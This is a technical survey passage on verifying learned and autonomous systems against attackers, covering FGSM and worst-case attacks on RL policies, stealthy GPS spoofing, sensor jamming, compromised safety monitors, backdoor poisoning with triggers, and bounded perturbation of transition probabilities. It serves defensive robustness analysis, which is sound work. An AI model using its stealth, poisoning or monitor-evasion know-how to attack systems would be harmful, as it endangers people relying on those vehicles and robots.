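*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compares a known attack with the worst possible one on the same policies. It extends COOL-MC, the tool that queries a policy network for an action in each state while building the model. The policies take a list of whole numbers as input, such as a taxi's position, its fuel level and the number of jobs it has finished. With ε = 1, the attacker can change a fuel level of 7 to 6 or 8. The attacker knows the network's weights and the model of the environment, and can alter the input at every step.

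Their known attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works out for each input whether raising or lowering it would make the network less inclined to choose its current action, then moves the input by ε in that direction:

ν(s) = s + ε · sign(∇J(s, π(s)))

The loss function J measures how far the network is from choosing the action π(s), and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the inputs. Gross and colleagues also use a version that changes only one input.

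COOL-MC builds the chain under attack by giving the policy ν(s) instead of s:

P(s, s′) = δ(s, π(ν(s)))(s′)

Storm then computes the probability of a PCTL property φ with and without the attack. The absolute difference between the two is the property impact. Gross and colleagues calculate this impact for each input, then attack the input with the highest value. They call this a property impact attack. Earlier attacks on such policies aimed to reduce the total reward, but a property impact attack can have a more specific aim, such as making the taxi run out of fuel *after* it has picked up a passenger.

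An impact of 0 shows only that one attack fails. To cover all attacks on a chosen input, Gross and colleagues collect every action that an ε-bounded change can produce:

Ω(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ differs from s by at most ε in the chosen input }

If the model allows every action in Ω(s), it becomes an MDP, and Storm finds the worst case P\* over all attacks. The policy is (ε, α)-robust for the property if

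|P\*(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ α

where α is the largest change in probability that the designer will accept. (It has nothing to do with the perception abstraction α.) Because the inputs are whole numbers, COOL-MC can simply try every allowed value. A single input needs at most 2ε + 1 queries per state, so Ω(s) is neither too small nor too large.

Gross and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose state is a number x from 0 to 4. The policy chooses among three actions and, without an attack, never reaches x = 2. With ε = 1, the attacker can make the policy see x − 1, x or x + 1. The attacker needs to alter only one observation, reporting 2 when x is 1. The policy then chooses the action meant for state 2, which takes the system from state 1 to state 2. The attack therefore raises the maximum probability of reaching x = 2 from 0 to 1, so the policy is not (1, α)-robust for any α below 1. The scheduler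 that attains this maximum also specifies which value the attacker should report in each state.

The experiments covered a taxi, a robot avoiding obstacles, an electricity grid and a stock trader, all in small simulated environments. These are some of the results:

| Unwanted event | Altered input | ε | Impact of the worst attack | Impact of the property impact attack | Impact of FGSM on all inputs |
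|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | "Done" signal | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives around forever without a passenger | "Done" signal | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Robot collides within 100 steps | Position of an obstacle | 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | Non-renewable output | 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
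| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

(The paper gives the probabilities without an attack as 0.1 for a collision and 0.2 for a blackout. These don't fit its own impact figures, but 0.01 and 0.02 would.)

The worst attack can have a much larger impact than the known one. A designer who tested the stock trader with the property impact attack would conclude that an attacker can raise the probability of bankruptcy by at most 0.08, but the true maximum is 0.81. For the event that the taxi drives around without a passenger, the worst impact is 0, so the policy is (1, 0)-robust for that event and that input. Failed attacks could not have proved this, however many were tried.

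Altering every input at once was not always more effective. It never made the taxi run out of fuel with a passenger, because the taxi has to make some correct decisions to pick up a passenger. For the robot and the grid, it did slightly more damage than the "worst" attack in the table, which may change only one input. So a robustness result for one input does not cover an attacker who can alter several.

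Gross and colleagues also tried to repair the taxi's policy by training it for another 5,000 episodes with the "done" signal under attack. The property impact of that attack fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of attacking any other input rose to 1, so a developer who retrains a policy against one attack has to check the others again.

The robustness check needs more memory than the property impact attack because it builds an MDP instead of a Markov chain. The method alters a policy's numerical observations, not camera images. Its most similar example is a simplified version of the video game Freeway, in which the policy sees a small picture of the game and the attacker changes one pixel. Trying every combination of pixel changes would be impossible even for a tiny photograph, because with ε = 1 an image of 8 by 16 pixels has 3¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁶¹ altered versions.

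### Attacks on camera images

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using images of 8 by 16 pixels, and treated changes to the images as the actions of an MDP. Because there are too many possible changes to consider, they used a verifier to find the one that pushes the steering furthest to the left or right while altering no pixel by more than a limit δ. In the simplest version, the attacker has only two actions per step. A search algorithm then looks for a sequence of actions that takes the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centre line.

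Pixel values run from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.027, the search found no sequence of changes that took the aircraft off the taxiway. With δ = 0.028, the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps, and with δ = 0.04 after 11. Random changes were far less effective. Even when Julian and colleagues picked the most disruptive of 5,000 random changes with δ = 0.035 at each step, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the line.

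The successful attacks depended on timing. At δ = 0.035, the search found that the attacker had to steer the aircraft right and then sharply left, because steering constantly left was not enough. A test of single images would have missed this swing. The aircraft also had to cross the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easier to fool. When Julian and colleagues started the same attack from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft stayed on the taxiway if it crossed the line at a dash.

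This search looks for the most likely failure, assuming that small image changes are more likely than large ones. It is not model checking and doesn't compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Finding no failure at δ = 0.027 doesn't prove that none exists. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), a study of run-time protection, shows an attack with a limit of 0.021 that makes a similar simulated aircraft leave the runway, though with a different controller.

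Studies that model altered camera images and compute a probability of failure are hard to find. Lin and colleagues and Rober and colleagues analyse worst cases without probabilities, and *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests policies under attack in simulation. One obstacle is that a verifier certifies the network against changes to one given image, whereas a state of the model represents every image the camera might take there. Certifying a sample of images, such as the 1,000 in the braking example, gives only an estimate of the share on which an attacker can cause an error, with the same sampling errors as any other error rate.

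## How is an attacker who alters the data a system relies on modelled?

Suppose the braking car ignores detections wherever its map lists a harmless object, such as a sign above the road. If an attacker adds one false entry at the obstacle's position, the entry stays in the map until somebody corrects it, so all three looks fail and the car collides with probability 1. Spoiling one camera image, chosen in advance, raises the collision probability only to 0.1² = 0.01, because the car must also miss the obstacle in the other two images, which are genuine.

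False position fixes, false messages from other vehicles and poisoned training data last in the same way, as does false information in the memory of a language-model agent. The model therefore needs a variable that records the change:

| Altered data | What the model has to remember | What can end the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Position fix | True and believed position | A check against another source, such as a camera |
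| Map entry | Whether the entry is false | A corrected map |
| Messages from another vehicle | That vehicle's real and reported movement | Ignoring the vehicle |
| Training data | Whether the network is poisoned | Retraining on clean data |

### A true value and a belief

The TaxiNet program already has separate variables for the true heading and the estimate. But it overwrites the estimate in every cycle, so an old estimate does not affect a new one. A model of persistent false data has to carry the estimate over from one step to the next.

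Take a drone that flies north along a corridor. The variable x is its true column and xb is the column it believes it is in. Column 0 is the middle, and there are walls at columns 3 and −3. An attacker falsifies the drone's GPS signal so that it seems to have drifted one cell west. The drone corrects to the east, and is then one cell east of where it believes it is. The model treats the whole manoeuvre as a single choice by the attacker, who may shift x by one cell in each step without changing xb. A camera check then finds the true position with probability 0.5:

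```
[] pc=1 -> (pc'=2);
[] pc=1 -> (x'=x+1) & (pc'=2);
[] pc=1 -> (x'=x-1) & (pc'=2);
[] pc=2 -> 0.5:(xb'=x)&(pc'=3) + 0.5:(pc'=3);
[] pc=3 -> (x'=x-xb) & (xb'=0) & (pc'=1);
```

The three commands for pc=1 are the attacker's options. In the last line, the drone steers back to the middle by the distance it believes it is off. If the check has failed, xb is still 0 and the drone does nothing. (The program leaves out the northward movement, the step counter and the guards that stop a run at a wall.)

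To reach a wall, the attacker needs two failed checks in a row and then one more shift. The maximum probability of a crash is 0.25 within three steps, 0.5 within five and 0.83 within ten. If the drone got a reliable new position after every step, the attacker could never move it more than one cell, and the probability would be 0.

### Keeping the attack below the alarm

An attacker who moved the drone ten cells at once would probably set off an alarm. Modellers therefore impose a stealth constraint, which restricts the attacker to changes that a detector would miss. The simplest such constraint limits the size of each change, as in the corridor example.

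Small changes can still accumulate, as in the attack analysed in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024), which makes the false position drift away from the true one at a constant speed. A slower drift is harder to detect but takes longer to produce a given error. The attacker needs to falsify only the GPS signal, not the drone's motion sensors, and doesn't need a model of the drone. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), the false signal instead adds a constant offset, small enough to pass the receiver's integrity check, and the drone plans its later path from the wrong position.

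An attack can stay within a limit on each step and still be noticed, as Russo and Proutiere (2021) point out in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*. Suppose wind pushes the drone one cell east in 10% of steps. A single push is unremarkable, but ten in a row would happen by chance with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Russo and Proutiere instead measure statistically how detectable an attack is over time, and calculate how much less damage an attacker can do if the attack is to be harder to detect.

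Another option is to put the detector into the model. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe an alarm that sounds if more than one of the last four moves went wrong. The model then has to remember which of the previous three moves went wrong, which multiplies the number of states by up to eight. If each move goes wrong by chance with probability 0.1, a given window of four moves triggers the alarm with probability

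1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 · 0.1 · 0.9³ = 0.0523

and the first false alarm comes after 47 steps on average. An attacker can hide among these accidental errors.

Bozkurt and colleagues studied attacks on a robot's movement commands rather than its data, but the same constraint works for both. They used reinforcement learning to compute strategies for both sides. Their robot moves as intended with probability 0.8. Two wrong moves in a row raise an alarm, after which the system detects any attack in the next two steps. In a surveillance task, the attacker did nothing in three of the first four cells on the robot's most likely path, to avoid causing an anomaly before it was useful. In a second task, the attacker attacked next to a danger zone even after an alarm, because one more attack would move the robot into the zone with probability 0.8. A model that ends every run at detection would exclude such attacks.

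### Why an ordinary game checker can't hide the attack

The corridor drone follows a fixed rule. If the designer wants the checker to find the best route and the best times for a camera check, the model must also leave the drone's decisions open, and it becomes a stochastic game.

Like an MDP's schedulers, strategies in PRISM-games can use the whole state, including the true position x, which a real drone has no access to. In the corridor, a strategy that uses x would steer the drone back after every shift, so the drone would never hit a wall, even without a camera.

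Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, solve this problem for a drone whose human operator can check its position by looking at the camera feed. They start with a hidden-information game, in which each state contains:

- the true position t, which only the attacker knows
- the drone's belief u
- the set Ω of positions where the drone might be, given its orders
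- the player whose turn it is.

The function β lists the attacker's stealthy options for each order. For the order "north", β(N) = {NE, N, NW}, so the attacker can leave the drone on course or make it drift to the northeast or northwest cell.

Suppose the drone tries to fly north from zone A to zone C, but the attacker makes it fly north-east to zone D. Its true position t is then D, its estimated position u is C, and Ω = {B, C, D}, where B is the zone to the north-west. A camera check succeeds with probability p(t, u), which depends on both positions because some pairs of places are easier to tell apart. If the check succeeds, u becomes D; otherwise u stays C.

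### Delaying the attacker's moves

Elfar and colleagues keep the drone's true position hidden by delaying the attacker's moves. The drone gives all its orders up to the next camera check before the attacker chooses the drift for each one. The true position can't influence the drone's orders because the model hasn't determined it yet.

| Turn | Hidden-information game | Delayed-action game |
|---|---|---|
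| 1 | Drone orders "north" | Drone orders "north" |
| 2 | Attacker chooses north-east | Drone orders "north" |
| 3 | Drone orders "north" | Drone requests a camera check |
| 4 | Attacker chooses north | Attacker chooses north-east for the first order |
| 5 | Drone requests a camera check | Attacker chooses north for the second order |
| 6 | The check succeeds or fails | The check succeeds or fails |

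In both versions, when the operator looks at the camera feed, the drone is two cells north and one cell east of its start, but its estimated position is two cells due north. The check therefore succeeds with the same probability. But at turn 3 of the hidden-information game, the state already contains the drift, and an ordinary checker would let the drone react to it. In the delayed-action game, the drone gives its second order before any drift occurs.

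The delayed-action game needs a list w of the orders given since the last known position. The attacker reads the list from the beginning and chooses an option from β for each order. If the check succeeds, the belief becomes the true position and the list is empty again. If it fails, the model keeps the list, discards the attacker's choices and returns t to the last known position. At the next check, the attacker chooses again for every order on the list.

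The simulation theorem justifies the change of order. It covers every run of the hidden-information game that begins and ends in states where the drone knows its position. For each one, the delayed-action game has a run with the same moves, reordered as in the table, that reaches an equivalent end state with the same probability. Elfar and colleagues prove this by induction, first for the stretches between checks and then for the checks themselves. Any hidden-information game of this kind therefore has a delayed-action game that reproduces these runs and that an ordinary model checker can analyse.

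The theorem does not include the converse, and the delayed-action game may include attacks that a real attacker couldn't carry out. In the game, for example, the attacker knows all the drone's orders before choosing the first drift and can replace earlier drifts after a failed check. Elfar and colleagues consider the advance knowledge acceptable in a worst-case analysis, but they warn that the strategies are conservative and that the checker may find no workable strategy for some systems.

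The model's value for the drone's true position is out of date while the drone is issuing commands. To check a safety property that depends on the true position, the checker must therefore compute where the attacker could have taken the drone by then, even if no camera check is due.

### What the drone can guarantee

Elfar and colleagues applied the method to a drone on a map of 8 by 8 cells. It has to reach a target without entering hazard zones, which include the edges of the map. Each successful camera check gives the drone a known position, from which a new, smaller game begins. PRISM-games solves each of these subgames separately with the query

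```
<<uav>> Pmax=? [ !hazard U<=k (locate & reach) ]
```

This specifies the highest probability the drone can guarantee of avoiding hazards until a check succeeds at an acceptable location. The subgames then become the states of an MDP in which only the attacker still has choices to make.

In the first subgame, the best time for a check depended on when attacks could begin. If they could begin after the second step, a check at step 4 was most likely to succeed. If they could begin after the first step, step 3 was best, and by step 6 no remaining route was sure to avoid the hazards.

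For the whole mission, the drone needed at least three checks to have a chance of reaching the target against every attacker. With three, it can guarantee a probability of 33.7%, and the probability can be as high as 94.4%, depending on what the attacker does.

These are the model sizes and run times, on a desktop processor with 10 GB of memory reserved for the tool:

| Model | Orders considered | States | Time to build | Time to solve |
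|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subgame, attacks after step 1 | 4 | 11,608 | 2.8 s | 0.07 s |
| First subgame, attacks after step 1 | 7 | 876,550 | 231.7 s | 6.0 s |
| First subgame, attacks after step 2 | 4 | 6,678 | 2.4 s | 0.04 s |
| First subgame, attacks after step 2 | 7 | 524,942 | 145.4 s | 8.9 s |
| MDP of all subgames | – | 6,212 | 2.2 s | 2.5 s |

Each extra order makes the subgame about four or five times as large, so a single game for the whole flight would soon be too big. Splitting the mission at the checks avoids this as long as the checks are only a few steps apart.

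The 33.7% figure depends on the probabilities p(t, u), which Elfar and colleagues assigned according to landmarks and other map features. They mention separate work that obtained such probabilities from experiments with human operators. The figure also assumes that another detector catches any attack that shifts the drone by more than the permitted amount.

### Jamming the sensors that a system queries

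An attacker who jams a sensor withholds data instead of falsifying it. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) models a robot that chooses a movement and a set of sensors to query at each step. The attacker sees the true state and the query, then blocks some of the answers. The robot knows which sensors are jammed.

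Here each state of the game is a pair (s, B), where s is the true state and B, the belief, is the set of possible states. In one example, a movement can take the robot to state 0, 1, 2 or 7. The robot then queries sensor A, which covers states 0 and 1, and sensor C, which covers states 0, 2 and 3. If the robot is in state 1, A returns "yes" and C returns "no", so B = {1}. But if the attacker jams C, the robot receives only A's answer, so B = {0, 1}.

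Because the attacker can only block answers, B always contains the true state. This makes jamming easier to handle than a false position fix, which can leave the drone certain that it is somewhere it is not. The robot's strategy must make the same choice whenever B is the same. Udupa and colleagues compute the states from which such a strategy reaches the goal with probability 1 against every attack. Because they don't compute probabilities below 1, they only need to know which transitions are possible, not how probable each one is.

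In an example with eight states and five sensors, the robot could guarantee success from five starting states when there was no attack. It could still do so when the attacker could jam one of two particular sensors at a time, although it had to choose its queries more carefully. When the attacker could jam any one sensor, the robot could guarantee success from only four of the five. The computations took 4.3, 6.5 and 14.1 seconds respectively. The worst-case computation time grows exponentially with the number of states, because a system with n states has up to 2ⁿ possible beliefs.

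Modelling a jammer as a random fault is dangerous. If a sensor fails at random half the time, ten failures in a row have a probability of about 0.001, and a robot that keeps trying will eventually get an answer. An attacker can jam the sensor every time. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) analyses a robot that makes this mistake. In the paper's four-state example, the robot calculates that it will reach its goal with probability 1 from some states where an attacker can keep it away forever by repeating the same attack.

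A defender can also benefit from what the attacker doesn't know. In *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024), the defender has a hidden sensor. The attacker discovers the sensor when the defender first queries it, and can jam it only after a delay. On a network of 25 locations, the defender could guarantee success from 9 starting locations if the attacker could react at once, from 12 with a delay of one or two steps, and from 15 with a delay of three. The model has to count the steps since the defender revealed the sensor, and the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker already knew about the sensor.

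### False messages between vehicles

Vehicles that share data can mislead one another. *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2025) models a platoon, a line of cars that drive close together under joint control. A leader and three followers report position, speed and acceleration to a remote controller, which sends each follower an acceleration command to keep it 11 metres behind the car in front.

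Every car has one set of variables for its real movement and another for the movement it reports. Without an attack, the two sets are equal. After 30 seconds, the first follower begins to send false data. Its reported acceleration differs from the real one by a wave of amplitude A with a period of ten seconds, and the attacker adjusts the reported speed and position to match. The false reports therefore describe a physically possible movement, so checking that speed agrees with the change in position would not expose them.

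The wave in the acceleration averages out to zero, but the error in position grows by 5A/π metres per second on average. With A = −0.08, the car appears to fall behind by about 0.13 metres per second, and after 86 seconds the error is as large as the 11-metre gap. In a simulated run, the controller made the car close this apparent gap until it hit the leader. With A = +0.08, the car kept dropping back and did not collide.

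The cars' positions and speeds vary continuously, and the network delays and the leader's driving are random, so Bernardeschi and colleagues used statistical model checking. The tool simulates runs until it can estimate the probability of a property to the desired precision. They checked, for example, whether all three gaps stay within 15% of 11 metres during the first ten seconds of the attack. The probability was close to 1 for very small values of A and fell as A moved away from zero in either direction. They suggest using such probabilities to judge how much time a detector has before the attack disturbs the platoon.

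This method estimates the effect of an attack the analyst chooses. Unlike a checker that computes a maximum over schedulers, it doesn't search for the worst attack. Bernardeschi and colleagues tested only one form of false signal, and they note that very rare events may not appear in any simulated run.

### Compromised perception and safety monitors

An attacker may also alter the software that processes the data. In *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks*, Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023) model a car with a perception system and a safety monitor, an independent component that intervenes when the car is in danger. Road hazards occur at random, and each either passes or ends in an accident. The perception system normally overlooks 5% of them.

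A separate part of the model switches between "OK" and "Compromised". Attacks arrive at a rate of 0.1 per hour and half of them succeed, so the first success comes after 20 hours on average. Recovery takes 10,000 hours on average. The car is therefore almost certain to be compromised within 100 hours, and then it usually stays that way. While it is compromised, one or more of the other parameters get worse:

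| What the attack changes | Factor | Probability of an accident after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | – | 0.0042 |
| Share of hazards overlooked | 10 | 0.0042 |
| Time until an overlooked hazard is noticed | 1,000 | 0.0042 |
| Monitor's failure rate for correctly detected hazards | 10 | 0.14 |
| All of these, and the monitor's failure rates for overlooked and late-detected hazards | as above; 10 | Above 0.9 |

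The two attacks on the monitor that affect only overlooked or late-detected hazards also made almost no difference by themselves. Kosari and colleagues explain that the car detects 95% of hazards correctly, so an attack on the monitor's response to these has by far the most opportunities to cause harm. The combined attack is much worse than the sum of the separate ones because the effects multiply. If the car overlooks ten times as many hazards and each is ten times as likely to cause an accident, overlooked hazards cause a hundred times as many accidents.

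The absolute numbers are doubtful. With no attack, all the rates in the model are constant, so the accident probability should be roughly eleven times as high after 1,100 hours as after 100, but the published values are 0.0046 and 0.0042 respectively. Kosari and colleagues also say that their attack rates and success probabilities have no empirical basis. They aimed to rank the weaknesses. The main lesson for a modeller is to allow several components to be compromised at once.

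### Poisoned training data as a second confusion matrix

An attacker who poisons training data changes the network before deployment. In a backdoor attack, the network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) defines such an attack as a policy that performs almost optimally under normal conditions, paired with a trigger that makes it perform badly. *State Backdoor* (2026) applies the idea to robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. The attacker can alter only the model's fine-tuning data, and aims to leave the model's performance on clean tests almost unchanged.

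A confusion matrix from clean test images will therefore look normal. A model of the poisoned system needs a second matrix for inputs that contain the trigger, and a variable that determines which matrix applies:

α(s, ŝ) = α₀(s, ŝ) without the trigger, and α₁(s, ŝ) with it

There seems to be no published probabilistic model that encodes poisoning in exactly this way, but the construction needs nothing beyond the methods already described. For the braking car, suppose that the trigger is a sticker on the obstacle and that it lowers the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.05:

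```
[] !stopped & missed<3 & !trig -> 0.9:(stopped'=true) + 0.1:(missed'=missed+1);
[] !stopped & missed<3 & trig -> 0.05:(stopped'=true) + 0.95:(missed'=missed+1);
```

The collision probability depends on how the model sets the variable "trig":

| When the trigger is present | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.001 |
| At one look | 0.95 · 0.1² = 0.0095 |
| Throughout one approach in 1,000, at random | 0.999 · 0.001 + 0.001 · 0.857 = 0.0019 |
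| Throughout every approach that the attacker chooses | 0.95³ = 0.857 |

In the last row, the attacker's decision is left open at the start of the approach, and 0.857 is the maximum over the possible decisions. If the sticker stays on the obstacle, the model must set "trig" once per approach, not independently at each look.

The second matrix is hard to obtain. If engineers have found the trigger, they can add it to test images and count the errors. If they haven't, they can only assume the worst case, in which the network never detects the obstacle when the trigger is present. The collision probability is then at most 0.001 + q, where q is the probability that the trigger appears during an approach. This bound is useful if the trigger appears rarely and by chance, but not if an attacker can place it at will.

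*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) models perception modules that become compromised while the system is running. Several networks work in parallel, and "rejuvenation" restores compromised modules so that the healthy ones stay in the majority. For example, suppose the braking car has three networks that each miss the obstacle with probability 0.1, independently, and the car brakes only if at least two detect the obstacle. The probability that the system misses the obstacle is then 0.028 per look. This rises to 0.19 if an attacker makes one network miss every time, and to 1 if the attacker does this to two networks.

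In a model of poisoning, restoring a network would mean switching back from α₁ to α₀. The switch is justified only if the replacement was trained on clean data, because a fresh copy of a network that was poisoned in training contains the same backdoor. Similarly, three networks trained on the same poisoned data may all fail on the same trigger.

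## What if an attacker can shift the probabilities themselves?

The models so far represent an attack by what it does: a sticker hides an obstacle, or a false signal shifts a position. A coarser approach leaves out the mechanism and lets the attacker change the transition probabilities directly, within a limit. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, developed it for Markov chains. Write P for the chain's matrix of transition probabilities and P′ for the altered matrix. The distance between them is the largest change in any single entry:

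‖P − P′‖ = max |P(s, s′) − P′(s, s′)|, over all pairs of states s and s′

The attacker may choose any matrix P′ in the ε-ball around P, meaning any P′ within distance ε of P, as long as every row still sums to 1. Here ε limits the change in a probability, rather than the change in a pixel value as in an ε-bounded attack on an image. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can raise the braking car's miss probability from 0.1 to 0.2 at every look, so the collision probability rises from 0.001 to 0.2³ = 0.008.

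### Reweighting transitions or adding new ones

Attackers rarely control a whole system, so Oakley and colleagues let the modeller list the states or transitions that the attacker can reach. They also distinguish two kinds of attack. A structure-preserving attack changes only the probabilities of existing transitions. The other kind can also create new transitions by raising their probabilities above 0.

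One of their examples is a wireless protocol in which two senders that transmit at once each wait a random time before trying again. A structure-preserving attacker with access to a sender can make it wait longer, which delays messages. An attacker with access to the receiver can make it acknowledge a message the sender hasn't transmitted yet. The sender then moves on and the message never arrives, which was impossible in the original model.

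If the attacker can make the braking car's software drop the second image, the model gains a transition from the first look straight to the third, with a probability of up to 0.1. The worst collision probability is then 0.1 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.04 = 0.024, three times the structure-preserving figure.

An ε-ball may allow changes that make no physical sense if there is no list of vulnerable transitions. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) models a river that two companies share. If both discharge untreated wastewater, the water quality always falls by one level. With ε = 0.05, the ball also contains chains in which the quality sometimes falls from high to low in a single step. Deciding whether that can happen requires knowledge of the river.

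Forbidding new transitions is also risky for a perception network. TaxiNet never reported "right" for a left-heading aircraft in the test images, so a structure-preserving attacker can't cause this error in the model, but someone who alters the images might. A sensible compromise lets the attacker add new errors to the perception step but no new movements to the aircraft.

### Three problems and one optimisation

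Let φ be a property that the designer wants, such as "the car stops without a collision", and let δ be the largest drop in its probability that the designer will accept. The chain is robust if, for every allowed P′,

Pr(φ under P′) ≥ Pr(φ under P) − δ

Oakley and colleagues define three problems:

1. **Verification:** decide whether the chain is robust for a given δ.
2. **Largest loss:** find the greatest drop δ\* that any allowed attack can cause.
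3. **Attack synthesis:** find a matrix P′ that causes this drop.

For the braking car with ε = 0.1, the probability of stopping safely falls from 0.999 to 0.992, so δ\* = 0.007. The car is robust for δ = 0.01 but not for δ = 0.005. The worst attack raises all three miss probabilities to 0.2. Solving the third problem also answers the other two, because the worst matrix gives δ\*, which the designer can compare with δ. (The paper calls δ\* the maximal δ for which the chain is robust. It is really the smallest, since a chain that is robust for one δ is robust for every larger one.)

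Oakley and colleagues searched for the worst attack with SLSQP, a numerical optimiser that starts from one matrix and repeatedly moves to a better one nearby. Each step requires the probability of φ, and they compared two ways of computing it. Direct computation runs PRISM on the altered chain each time. The symbolic method, like FACT's analysis of TaxiNet, first derives a formula for the probability of φ. It does this with PARAM, a parametric model checker, using one parameter for each vulnerable probability. Each step then only substitutes numbers into the formula.

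If the chain has loops, the formula contains fractions. In an example from Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, a system moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability x and otherwise fails. From state 2 it returns to state 1 with probability y and otherwise succeeds. The success probabilities satisfy p₁ = x · p₂ and p₂ = y · p₁ + (1 − y). Substituting the second equation into the first gives

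p₁ = x(1 − y) / (1 − xy)

A parametric model checker removes states one after another in this way until the formula contains only parameters.

Oakley and colleagues timed both methods on grids with random movement probabilities:

| States | Vulnerable transitions | Direct computation | Symbolic: deriving the formula | Symbolic: searching for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.354 s | 0.052 s | 0.076 s |
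| 25 | 10 | 2.445 s | 124.316 s | 0.98 s |
| 25 | 20 | 4.884 s | Timed out | – |
| 100 | 5 | 12.19 s | 2.006 s | 1.089 s |
| 100 | 10 | 23.69 s | 717.126 s | 2.792 s |
| 100 | 20 | 67.616 s | Timed out | – |
| 225 | 5 | 59.32 s | Timed out | – |
| 225 | 10 | 134.714 s | Timed out | – |
| 225 | 20 | 290.201 s | Timed out | – |

Once the formula was derived, the search took less than three seconds, but deriving it soon became too slow. Jansen and colleagues explain that the derivation time grows exponentially with the number of parameters but only polynomially with the number of states. They give the example (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. With 20 parameters, that is more than a million terms. Direct computation finished in every case, taking almost five minutes on the hardest.

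Both methods depend on SLSQP, which can stop at an attack that is more damaging than nearby attacks but not the most damaging overall. If the loss it finds exceeds δ, the chain is not robust, but a more damaging attack may still exist when the loss is below δ.

There is a safer method for this distance because Oakley and colleagues prove that the ε-ball is equivalent to an interval Markov chain, in which each vulnerable probability may lie anywhere from P(s, s′) − ε to P(s, s′) + ε without going below 0 or above 1. A checker can therefore compute the worst case for reachability by value iteration, as it does for intervals that come from sampling. Value iteration lets the attacker choose new probabilities at each visit to a state, whereas Oakley and colleagues assume the attacker fixes them before the run. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves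 that the two versions give the same answer for reachability without a deadline. With a deadline, the interval method may err on the safe side by overstating the loss.

In *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) avoid the exact formula by fitting a polynomial to model-checking results for sampled parameter values. With enough samples, the polynomial's error exceeds a known margin for only a small share of the possible values. This guarantee is useful when the parameters vary by chance between deployments, but an attacker can choose values from that small share.

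### Attacks on a protocol and a robot

Zeroconf is a protocol that lets a new device choose its own network address. In the experiment by Oakley and colleagues, the device picks at random from 65,024 addresses, 50,000 of which are already in use. It then waits up to ten ticks for a warning that its address is taken. An attacker who made warnings less likely did more damage by acting in the first five ticks than in the last five, and the most by acting in all ten. The later ticks matter less because a device that has already received a warning never reaches them.

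They also tested a robot that had 200 steps to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid. Without an attack, it succeeded with a probability above 95%. An attacker who controlled five cells and could add transitions reduced this to almost 0 with ε = 0.3. A structure-preserving attacker with three cells could reduce it only to 85%. The second attacker also controlled fewer cells, but structure-preserving attacks did less damage in the other comparisons too.

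On a smaller grid of nine cells, one hazard was unreachable in the original chain, and the worst attack added transitions that led to it. Oakley and colleagues then let the attacker control one cell at a time. A cell next to a hazard was valuable whether or not the attacker could add transitions, while another cell was much less valuable to an attacker who couldn't. A designer can rank components this way to decide which to protect first.

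### The shape of the budget

The maximum distance gives every entry its own allowance of ε, so an attacker who uses the full allowance in one state has just as much left for the next. Other limits can give very different results for the braking car:

| Limit on the rises in the three miss probabilities | Worst collision probability |
|---|---|
| Each may be up to 0.1 | 0.2³ = 0.008 |
| Each may be up to 0.1, but only at two looks | 0.2² · 0.1 = 0.004 |
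| Their squares may sum to 0.1² | 0.158³ ≈ 0.0039 |
| They may sum to 0.1 | 0.133³ ≈ 0.0024 |
| Only one look may change, by up to 0.1 | 0.2 · 0.1² = 0.002 |

If the rises may sum to 0.1, the attacker raises the risk most by dividing that total equally among the looks, because putting it all into one look gives a risk of only 0.002. All five limits allow some miss probability to rise by 0.1, so stating "ε = 0.1" without saying which distance ε bounds leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of four.

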